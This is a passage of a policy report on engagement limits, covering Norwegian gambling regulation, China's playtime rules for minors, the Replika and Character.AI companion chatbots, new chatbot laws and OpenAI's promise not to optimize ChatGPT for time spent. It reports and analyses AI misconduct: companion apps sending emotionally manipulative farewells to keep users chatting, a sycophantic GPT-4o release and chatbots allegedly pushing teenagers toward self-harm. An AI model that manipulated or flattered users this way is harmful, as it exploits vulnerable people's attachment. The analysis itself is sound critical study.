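Competition from foreign sites also gives a state company a respectable reason to attract more gamblers. Norwegian officials call this channelling. Tore Bell, the regulator's head of gambling, said in Focus Gaming News' *Is Norway winning its war on unlicensed gambling?* that its "side effect" is that the state-approved operators get more players, and many of the youngest choose the riskiest games. KongKasino gained almost 50,000 customers in 2025.

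In September 2026 the government proposed letting Norsk Tipping offer online poker, which it considers a high-risk game. The company had asked for permission two years earlier, pointing out that 100,000 to 130,000 Norwegians already play poker on foreign sites. The proposal caps losses at NOK 5,000 a day (Tupikova, 2026, *Norway Proposes Letting Norsk Tipping Offer Online Poker*), so a player could lose NOK 20,000 in four days. A spokesman for Spillavhengighet Norge, an organisation concerned with gambling addiction, told Lexander and Kessel that poker players might be tempted by the other games offered alongside poker, but that a game this popular could not go entirely unregulated.

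### A compulsory break that failed

Norsk Tipping also has to interrupt long sessions. It used to impose a 90-second break after about an hour of continuous play, according to *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*. Regulations now require a break of at least 15 minutes after an hour on KongKasino.

On August 28, 2025, a customer played the slot game Jackpot 6000 for nearly two hours without a break. A break was due after an hour, but the customer was then in a bonus round, which the software did not count as play. The round lasted 43 minutes, so the system treated it as a break. According to Lotteritilsynet's *Vedtak med pålegg om retting og tvangsmulkt* (2026), the customer complained the same day, but Norsk Tipping did not propose a solution until March 2026, and the regulator thought it only partly solved the problem.

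Norsk Tipping argued that the regulations do not define "an hour of play". The regulator replied that the words have their ordinary meaning and that a player chasing a bonus is not having a break. In June 2026 the regulator ordered the company to fix the fault by November 15 or pay NOK 15,000 a day. A year of fines would total about NOK 5.5 million, or 0.07% of the company's 2025 profit.

The regulator has imposed larger penalties, including fines totaling NOK 117 million against Norsk Tipping over four cases in 2025, according to Lotteritilsynet's *Årsrapport 2025*. One fine, of NOK 36 million, was for a fault that for four months in 2024 prevented users of the iPhone and iPad app from excluding themselves from gambling. But the total was only 1.5% of a year's profit, and no private owner bore the loss. State ownership makes it easier to impose a limit that costs money, but it also makes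 fines a weaker punishment for failing to apply the limit properly.

### Limits that gamblers choose for themselves

Customers of Norsk Rikstoto, Norway's horse-betting monopoly, can set their personal loss limits at any level. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* examined 104,413 customers who bet in both 2021 and 2023. About 85% had a personal loss limit, far more than the 1.8% of teenagers who adopted Instagram's optional break reminder. But only 9.1% changed their limit during 2021. Half of the new limits were NOK 10,000 or more, and one was NOK 1.5 million. The 85% figure includes limits that high, even though they restrict nobody.

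Regulations now cap total losses on horse betting at NOK 20,000 a month, according to Lotteritilsynet's *Vedtak om ilegging av overtredelsesgebyr* (2026). But customers can choose to add their winnings from the past 365 days to their loss limits, and Norsk Rikstoto says 97% of its high-risk customers have done so. The people who most need a limit may be the first to opt out of part of it when they can.

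How easily people can find a voluntary tool also matters a great deal. In November 2025 Norsk Tipping made its buttons for taking a break and for self-exclusion easier to find, after the regulator told it the existing design was not good enough. Self-exclusions from all its games then rose by 200%, and from KongKasino by 350%. Few people reversed their decision. Apparently many gamblers had wanted to stop but had not found the button, even though no investor was pressing the company for growth.

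Private companies have also limited gambling voluntarily. The online bookmaker bwin capped how much customers could deposit and enforced the cap through their accounts. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) studied two years of betting records from 47,000 bwin customers and found that only 160, or 0.3%, ever exceeded the limit. Those 160 bet more often and in larger amounts than other customers, and their gambling became slightly worse after they exceeded it. The cap probably cost bwin little. A company that sets and enforces its own cap can also raise it.

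Since October 2024, new online gamblers in the Netherlands can deposit at most €350 a month, or €150 if they are 24 or younger, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Measures introduced to ensure better protection for online gamblers* (2024). They can set a higher limit only after personal contact, which makes it harder to raise it on impulse.

### China's limits on playing time

China's rules apply to every company that offers online games. Xiao (2021), in *People's Republic of China Legal Update*, compares the two main versions.

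| | From November 2019 | From September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Playing time for under-18s | 1.5 hours on weekdays, 3 hours on weekends and public holidays | 1 hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays |
| Permitted hours | 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 8 p.m. to 9 p.m. |
| Total in a normal week | 13.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Play without an identity check | Up to an hour every 15 days | None |

Players register with an official identity document, usually a resident identity card. The game uses it to work out their age, logs minors out when their time is up and blocks them until the next permitted hour. This works only if the person playing is the person who registered. Children can borrow a parent's account, buy an adult's account online or connect to a foreign server, and the rules do not cover offline games. Some companies scan players' faces to catch children on adult accounts, though the 2021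 rules do not explicitly require this. In 2026 Tencent, China's largest games company, added age estimation and voice analysis, according to Deep News' *Tencent Gaming Unveils Enhanced 2026 Summer Youth Protection Initiative*.

Tencent could afford to comply because players under 16 accounted for only 2.6% of its Chinese games revenue in the second quarter of 2021. That August it voluntarily adopted stricter limits than the 2019 rules required, and within weeks the government imposed even stricter ones on the whole industry. While Tencent's limits were voluntary, a rival could have attracted its young players by letting them play longer, but the new rules made that illegal. The same reasoning supports laws requiring break reminders in chatbots. However, it holds only if the laws are enforced against small companies as well as famous ones, and China has many small games companies.

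### What seven billion hours of play could show

The largest study of the 2019 rule found no sign that it worked. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, used records from Unity, a company whose software many developers use to build games and track how long people play them. The records covered 7 billion hours of play in China by 2.4 billion gamer profiles, in the 11 weeks before the rule took effect and the 11 weeks after. (One person can have several profiles.)

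The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days of a week. On average, 0.77% of profiles showed heavy play each week before the rule and 0.88% after it, an increase in the odds by a factor of 1.14. The researchers had decided in advance that only a factor of 2 would matter in practice, so they did not conclude that the rule had backfired. Over the same weeks, heavy play rose even more in Belgium, Poland and Sweden, which had no such rule. A separate analysis of 10,000 individual players and a check of the weeks around the 2021 change also found no reduction.

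But the study could have missed the rule's effect even if the rule had stopped all heavy play by minors, because it applied only to minors and Unity's records do not include players' ages. Zendle and colleagues cite Tencent's figure that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. Suppose minors also made up 6.4% of heavy players in Unity's data. If the rule had stopped all of them, heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72% of profiles. That drop is far smaller than a factor of 2, and ordinary variation would have hidden it. The odds of heavy play in a week after the rule ranged from 39% lower to 68% higher than in a week before it, depending on which two weeks are compared.

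Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that adults could be masking a fall among minors, but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their data are consistent with that explanation but don't support it strongly. The data also came mainly from small companies' games, which children may have moved to when the large companies shut them out.

Surveys of young people give results more favorable to the 2021 rule. Wang, in *Restricting Video Games in China*, used a national survey of people aged 16 to 19 to compare minors with those who had just become adults, before and after the change. Among high school students, the rule cut minors' total internet use by about 56 minutes a day, or roughly a fifth. The share who played games fell by about 10 percentage points, from 58%. Wang found no measurable improvement in their studying, grades or health. Because the 2019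 rule already applied during the earlier survey, these figures measure only what the stricter rule added.

Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 younger children, averaging just under 11 years old. The children reported that their playing time had fallen from 60 minutes a day to 44, and 94% complied with the rule by the researchers' measure. But 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, and the law allows three. The difference may come from offline games, which the rule does not cover, or from children who borrowed an account and would not admit it.

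The same group had earlier surveyed 430 adolescents who used to play for at least two hours a day (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*). Of these, 14% said they got round the 2021 rule by using a relative's identity and 3% by renting an account. When the limit stopped them from playing, 59% watched short videos instead. Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, objected that the researchers had ignored the 2019 rule, which these adolescents must already have been breaking. If so, the survey is also evidence that the 2019 rule was easy to evade.

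Together, these surveys suggest that the 2021 rule reduced play, but it is unclear how much of the saved time went to other screens. Games companies have better evidence, because they must record their players' ages and playing time, but they have not given those records to independent researchers. By contrast, *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* notes that Norsk Tipping gave Norway's public health institute its customers' account data without restrictions. The Norwegian researchers could see what each customer spent, but not what the same person lost on foreign sites.

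## Companion chatbots: Replika, Character.AI and the laws that followed

Companion chatbots are AI products that people talk to as friends, romantic partners or fictional characters. Many users grow attached to one companion, so limiting it may be more like taking away a relationship than a feed of videos. Two of the best-known companion apps have imposed limits. Replika partly reversed its restriction within two months. Character.AI has kept minors out of open-ended chats for a year, but the company has gone bankrupt and is selling the app.

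### Replika gives erotic role-play back

Replika offers basic conversation for free and charges for extras, which in early 2023 included erotic role-play. Roughly half of its users had designated their companion a romantic partner, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026).

On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority said the app put minors and emotionally fragile people at risk and did not check users' ages. That month Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide, as *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) recounts. Companions that had flirted back now replied, "let's change the subject". The order applied only to Italy, so it did not require the worldwide removal.

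Replika gave users no warning of the update, and many described grief like that after a breakup. On the app's Reddit forum, the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. The timing makes the update the likely cause, though people who post there are probably more attached to their companions than the average user.

In late March, Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, announced that anyone who had signed up before February 1 could switch back to the January version of their companion. Erotic role-play remained unavailable to newer users. The full restriction had lasted about seven weeks.

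Restoring a paid feature helped both Luka's revenue and its distressed users, so we can't tell from the rollback which mattered more to the company. The rollback does show why companion makers have trouble limiting use once people depend on a product. Taking part of it away can hurt those users, and the company can truthfully give that as its reason for restoring a feature that made money. Luka kept the restriction only for new users, who had not yet formed an attachment.

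The Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025 for breaches of data protection law, including poor age checks, and not for making users dependent.

### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Character.AI lets people create chatbot characters and talk to those that others have made. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by November 25, as Fortune (2025) reported. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would shrink as the date approached. After that, they could still use the characters to make videos and stories.

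Several families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots pushed teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. One case concerned a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after becoming deeply involved with a character. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company settled multiple lawsuits in 2026.

In its explanation, Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). It was notable for a chatbot company to raise the possibility that the conversations themselves were a problem, not just the occasional harmful reply. The company was also under political pressure. A day earlier, two US senators had announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

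The ban depends on knowing who is a minor. Character.AI built a model that estimates a user's age partly from the characters they choose to chat with, according to Techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. It also planned to use outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service, and to ask for a face scan or identity document if those failed, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described doubts about the age checks. A parent can see whether an account with a child's real birth date still opens a chat, but nobody outside the company can count the children who registered as adults and got past the model.

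### What the ban cost and whether it has lasted

About 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users reported being under 18. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, said earlier protections had driven away much of that audience, including filtered characters, limits on romantic conversations and notices about time spent. He expected the ban to drive away more.

The minors who remained used the app heavily. Sherwood News reports that younger users visited 26 times a month and typically stayed for 18 minutes, or nearly eight hours a month. ChatGPT's users visited 13 times for about six minutes, or a little over an hour. Character.AI therefore gave up a lot of use with its ban, probably a larger share than the 5% of time that Facebook lost in late 2017. Lawsuits had made keeping those users expensive, so the ban is better evidence that legal risk can change a company's behavior than that Character.AI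 would have accepted the loss without that risk.

Some of the teenagers were distressed, as Replika's users had been. One wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days," according to WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*. Anand did not reverse the decision, but he said he expected to bring typed chats back for minors once the technology allowed better safeguards.

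Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and the ban's future now depends on a new owner. The ban may have contributed to the bankruptcy by reducing use. Legal costs also contributed, but the business was unsustainable even without them, according to company court filings reported by Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

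Two days after the filing, attorneys general for 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court what they would expect of any buyer. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) lists their conditions, which include effective age checks and the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers. The attorneys general noted that the holders of 2.1 million American accounts had said they were under 18. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that by late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the sale of the chats. The bid at that time was for $10 million and put no privacy limits on the buyer.

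The auction raised the price of the app to over $32 million. The winning bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in November and backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) also states a concession, that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to the buyer. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

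Leaving those accounts out protects only the minors who gave their real age. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult may have a chat history that goes to the buyer with everyone else's. The buyer says it is committed to maintaining Character.AI's safety standards, but WhatsApp's users also heard reassurances when the app was sold. A buyer that paid $32 million for a loss-making app will want to increase its revenue, and could do so by letting teenagers back in. The attorneys general are the main reason to expect that it won't readmit them.

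### What companion apps say when people try to leave

Barring some people from an app does not limit how hard its developer tries to keep everyone else using it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies one moment when these efforts are easy to observe, when a user says goodbye.

The researchers tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

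| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The app sold no premium extras at the time. With only one such app in the sample, nobody can tell whether its legal form, its revenue or its purpose explains the difference.

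The researchers then tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and send a farewell. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

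| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at "one more thing" to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
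| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer, but not because people were enjoying the conversation. The hint at "one more thing" worked through curiosity. The others often provoked anger or a polite second goodbye, and in a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave. Under Allcott and colleagues' distinction between addictive and merely engaging features, these replies look closer to addictive, because they extend a conversation that the user has just chosen to end.

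The most effective reply, a hint at "one more thing", was also the safest for the company. People recognized it as manipulative, but it made them no more likely to say they would quit or complain to others, or to think the company deserved to be sued. Customers are therefore unlikely to leave over this kind of teasing, though they may leave over begging. A company that A/B tested these replies would probably keep the teasing one.

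The apps do not seem to have been tuned that finely. If their makers had selected replies for how much longer they kept users chatting, the "one more thing" hint should have made up most of the manipulative replies, but it made up only 16%. Some of the others may come from a language model playing a needy character without anyone at the company having asked for it. Either way, the company benefits from the extra use and can decide whether to remove the cause.

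The gain per conversation is small. In the data De Freitas and colleagues collected from Flourish, people said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations. If a companion used the best hook every time and gained 82 seconds, it would add about nine seconds to the average conversation, or roughly 1% of an 18-minute session. An A/B test on millions of people would detect that difference, though no user would notice it. The experiments measured only a single visit by paid participants, so they cannot show whether such replies make people return more or less often.

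### What the new laws require

California, New York and China have all adopted rules for companion chatbots since 2025.

| | California (SB 243) | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 | July 15, 2026 |
| Services covered | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | AI that simulates a human relationship in sustained, personal conversations | AI services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally |
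| Reminder | Every three hours, for users known to be minors: take a break, and this is not a human | At the start and every three hours, for everyone: this is not a human | After two hours of continuous use: take a break (December 2025 draft) |
| Who enforces it | Injured users, by suing | The state attorney general | The Cyberspace Administration of China and other authorities |
| Penalty | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day | Liability for providers that do not comply |

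California's law lets people who suffer an injury sue for damages, a court order and legal fees. If a company failed to remind 100,000 minors and courts counted one violation for each, it could owe $100 million, or $1,000 per violation. But each minor would have to show an injury, and missing a reminder is seldom an obvious one. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that the duty applies only to users the operator knows are minors. An operator that avoids learning users' ages therefore has fewer people to remind. Companies that make general-purpose assistants may not know whether the law covers them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

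An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the bill's July text. A version summarized by the California State Assembly also required outside audits with a public summary. Legislators dropped both requirements before the bill became law. The first would have covered the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied, and the second would have given outsiders a way to learn about tactics they had not thought to test for.

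New York's law protects users of all ages, but they cannot sue under it. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that fines go to a suicide prevention fund. A year of maximum fines would come to about $5.5 million. The governor's announcement, carried by Flack Broadcasting, presented the three-hour notice as a way to "interrupt extended use", but the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) only requires the notice to state that the user is not communicating with a human. The companion does not have to suggest a break.

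A later New York bill, S9051B, mentions engagement by name. According to AlgeriaTech, it prohibits engagement features that "supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails" and carries penalties of $25,000 per violation. Under the bill, a companion could still be designed to keep people talking, as long as it did not override a safeguard to do so.

China's rules have the broadest aim. Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe the December 2025 draft as targeting addiction and other psychological harms. The draft required companies to assess users' emotions and to ask users to take a break after two hours (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The final measures, which five government departments issued in April 2026, also require safety assessments. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that companies must report to provincial regulators before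 launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The threshold of 100,000 monthly users is low enough to reach many small companies. The reports also give regulators regular information from inside the company, which neither American law provides for engagement.

American state legislators have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). Ambrose, of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, warns of a patchwork of rules that copies ineffective ideas from social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) uses Character.AI to argue for legal duties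 in place of voluntary commitments. Character.AI acted only after families had sued, which supports the case for legal duties, but its ban is only as good as its age checks, which supports Ambrose's doubts about age verification.

### Whether a reminder reduces use

A reminder every three hours will rarely appear, because the typical session of a young Character.AI user lasted 18 minutes, a tenth of the time needed to trigger one. Suppose 1,000 sessions average 18 minutes and ten of them last four hours. Total use would fall by 3.3% if all ten users stopped at the three-hour reminder, and by 0.3% if only one did. As with Instagram's break reminder, people who make many short visits might never see it.

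More frequent reminders would reach more people, but they may not have much effect either. In late 2024 Character.AI began showing all users a reminder after an hour of chatting, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. Anand said the company had lost young users because of its earlier protections, but these also included filters and limits on romance, which seem likelier reasons to leave. TikTok's one-hour prompt is a closer test of reminders alone, although TikTok isn't a chatbot. Kentucky alleges that the prompt reduced teenagers' use by only 1.4%.

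Telling users they are talking to a machine probably does even less to shorten conversations. The participants in the farewell experiment knew from the start they were talking to an AI companion, and the manipulative replies kept them talking anyway. Many answered politely, and some reassured the companion that they would be back. The notice may keep people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, which is a good reason to require it, but it should not count as a limit on engagement.

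A rule against manipulative farewells would address the companion's behavior directly, and outsiders could check compliance. De Freitas and colleagues tested the six apps without internal data, and the two people judging the replies almost always agreed. A regulator could repeat the test every month with new accounts and different goodbyes. Companies might respond by moving the manipulation a few messages earlier, so the regulator would have to keep changing the test.

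## OpenAI's promise not to optimize ChatGPT for time spent

In January 2026, a few weeks before it began showing ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This promise is harder for a regulator to test than a companion chatbot's farewells, which appear on the screen, because it concerns what staff aim for when they train a model and choose which version to release. Most of the evidence on whether OpenAI keeps the promise comes from its own explanations and from employees who talked to reporters.

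### How return visits helped to choose a model

When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it mainly blamed training. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Return visits also influenced which version of a ChatGPT update OpenAI released, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions and chose the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety for an A/B test with some users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and four employees said users were also more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered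 users too much and was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI wrote of the A/B test only that participants seemed to like the model. It also wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the tone team had opened a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never reached the formal review.

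So even if OpenAI never trained a model to bring people back, it may still have released the version that brought back the most. Choosing between finished versions is a weaker form of optimization than training, but its effect accumulates over successive updates. Suppose that five versions differ at random in their effect on the daily return rate, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the version with the highest return rate will be about 1.2 points above the mean. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If it had chosen the highest of five such versions each time, the rate would have risen by almost 6 points without any reward signal for return visits. The real effect would be smaller, because A/B tests are noisy and OpenAI considers other results too.

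The withdrawal is evidence in OpenAI's favor, because the company gave up, within days, a version that had brought people back more often. But its most vocal users were already ridiculing the model, so keeping it could have hurt OpenAI more than dropping it. OpenAI also went back only to its March version, even though Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, were too sycophantic. Staff did not want to lose the March version's gains in math, science and coding.

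Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's personality "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This commitment is more relevant to engagement than a promise about time spent, because it covers the kind of decision in which return visits had counted in HH's favor. Outsiders can see OpenAI keeping it only when the company announces that it has held a model back.

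### A break reminder and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It argued that its goals matched its users' goals because people whom ChatGPT helps will subscribe for the long term. That argument applies best to people who might pay. By December 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying subscribers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), so more than nine in ten users were not paying.

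In the same post, OpenAI introduced a break reminder. During a long session, users see a message suggesting that this might be a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which is labeled as a way to end the conversation. Users don't have to turn the reminder on, which makes it stronger than Instagram's original one. But OpenAI did not define a long session, and it said it would keep adjusting when the reminders appear. It could move the threshold from one hour to four without breaking its promise, and few users would notice. OpenAI also did not estimate how much the reminder would reduce use.

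Three days later OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. A Stanford team found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But some users told OpenAI that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026.

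As with Replika, nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI acted more to comfort distressed users or to keep them paying. But OpenAI's reversal was narrower than Replika's. GPT-5 remained the default, so most people got the less flattering model unless they chose otherwise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time, too few to change total use much but enough for a loud protest.

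### A target of 5% more daily users

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to the Times.

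OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, replied that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals. She said it also pays attention to whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

The target did not contradict the August post, in which OpenAI had said it tracked return visits. But tracking a number is different from giving staff less than three months to raise it. Staff could meet such a target harmlessly, by attracting new people or making the model more useful, or they could meet it by making ChatGPT more flattering. The number of daily users would not show which they had done.

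OpenAI had reason to distrust that number. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent visits are therefore a poor sign of benefit for the people most at risk, although this does not prove that heavy use harmed them, since people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more.

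In 2020, OpenAI employees argued over whether to allow Replika to run on the company's technology, as it then did. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

### From a last resort to $1 billion a year

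In 2024 Altman said ads would be "a last resort for us as a business model" and that he found the idea of mixing them with AI "uniquely unsettling", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). In May 2025 OpenAI hired Fidji Simo to run its applications. Digiday reports that she had spent a decade at Meta, where she led the launch of ads in Facebook's News Feed and later ran the Facebook app. By July, Altman was saying he was "not totally against" ads.

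Simo announced the ads on January 16, 2026, along with five principles, one of which included the promise not to optimize for time spent. OpenAI began testing them on February 9 with adults in the United States. In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them, though it gave no figures. By August 31 the ads were in more than 40 countries and earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. By October 21 they were in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

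OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, says they can pay either each time someone sees an ad or each time someone clicks on it. They can also have the system look for people likely to take a further step, such as buying something. Advertisers compete in an auction that also takes relevance into account, and OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. By the end of August, most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or outcomes.

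When advertisers pay by click instead of by view, an extra answer with an ad below it earns OpenAI money only if someone clicks the ad. Suppose one ad in a hundred gets a click, worth $4. Each ad shown then earns 4 cents on average, so a five-minute conversation about tents with three ads earns 12 cents. A two-hour conversation about depression costs money to run but earns nothing from ads, because OpenAI does not allow them near mental health topics.

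Advertising therefore gives OpenAI little direct reason to prolong the conversations that cause the most concern. It does give OpenAI a reason to want people to open ChatGPT whenever they are thinking of buying something, which daily users are more likely to do. OpenAI can pursue daily visits without optimizing for time spent, so keeping the promise probably costs it very little advertising revenue.

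### The principle that later posts leave out

OpenAI has restated its advertising principles several times, but not always in full.

| Principle | January 16, 2026 | February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads do not influence answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advertisers cannot see conversations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users control personalization | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users can pay to avoid ads | Yes, "always" | Yes | Not mentioned |
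| OpenAI does not optimize for time spent | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Trust and user experience come before revenue | Yes | Not mentioned | Trust is the "North Star", with no mention of revenue coming second |

The February post has the same five headings as the January one. Under "Long-term value", where the January post had made the promise about time spent, the February post instead described how ads could help people discover products they would love. It ended by saying what "will always remain true": answers are independent, conversations are private and people have meaningful control. When OpenAI expanded the test in March, it named the same three as its core principles.

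OpenAI did not withdraw its promise about time spent by leaving it out of later posts, and the February and August posts both refer to the company's advertising principles. WhatsApp went further when it changed its promise from no ads to no "third-party banner ads". OpenAI may also have had an innocent reason for the omission, since the later posts were partly aimed at advertisers, who care more about where their ads appear than about how long people chat. Still, OpenAI kept repeating the promises that users can partly check on their own screens, such as ad labels and personalization settings, but stopped repeating the one about its internal goals, which users cannot check.

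### What the promise forbids

OpenAI's promise, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," is narrow. It covers minutes of use but not messages, daily users, retention or revenue, and it does not cover OpenAI's other products. OpenAI also did not specify whether "optimize" refers to the rewards used in training, the choice between versions or the targets given to staff.

OpenAI also described its practice on time spent only in the present tense, so it could change that practice later and argue that the sentence had been true when published. In the same list, by contrast, it wrote that it would "always" offer a way to avoid ads and that it "never" sells data to advertisers. It did add that its commitment to putting users first "won't change", but that commitment is too vague for anyone to show that the company has broken it.

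| Practice | Does the promise forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Rewarding a model in training for longer sessions | Yes |
| Releasing a version because its sessions are longer | Yes, on a natural reading |
| Releasing a version because more people return daily | No |
| Telling staff to raise daily users by 5% | No |
| Ending answers with offers that invite another message | Only if the aim is more time |
| Steering conversations towards topics that attract ads | No, but it could break the promise that answers are based on what is most helpful |
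| Tracking minutes and showing them to managers | No |

OpenAI could keep this promise even if total time on ChatGPT rose substantially. Sherwood News reported that in late 2025 the typical ChatGPT user visited 13 times a month for about six minutes each time, or 78 minutes in all. If OpenAI persuaded that person to visit 20 times a month, the total would rise 54%, to 120 minutes, without any session getting longer. The HH version and the Code Orange target were both aimed at more frequent use, so the promise would not have ruled out either.

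Time spent is also becoming a worse measure of dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI pointed out in August 2025 that its agent can book an appointment or summarize an inbox while the user is elsewhere. Someone who hands over more and more of these tasks may rely heavily on ChatGPT while spending less time in it each month.

### What would show a breach

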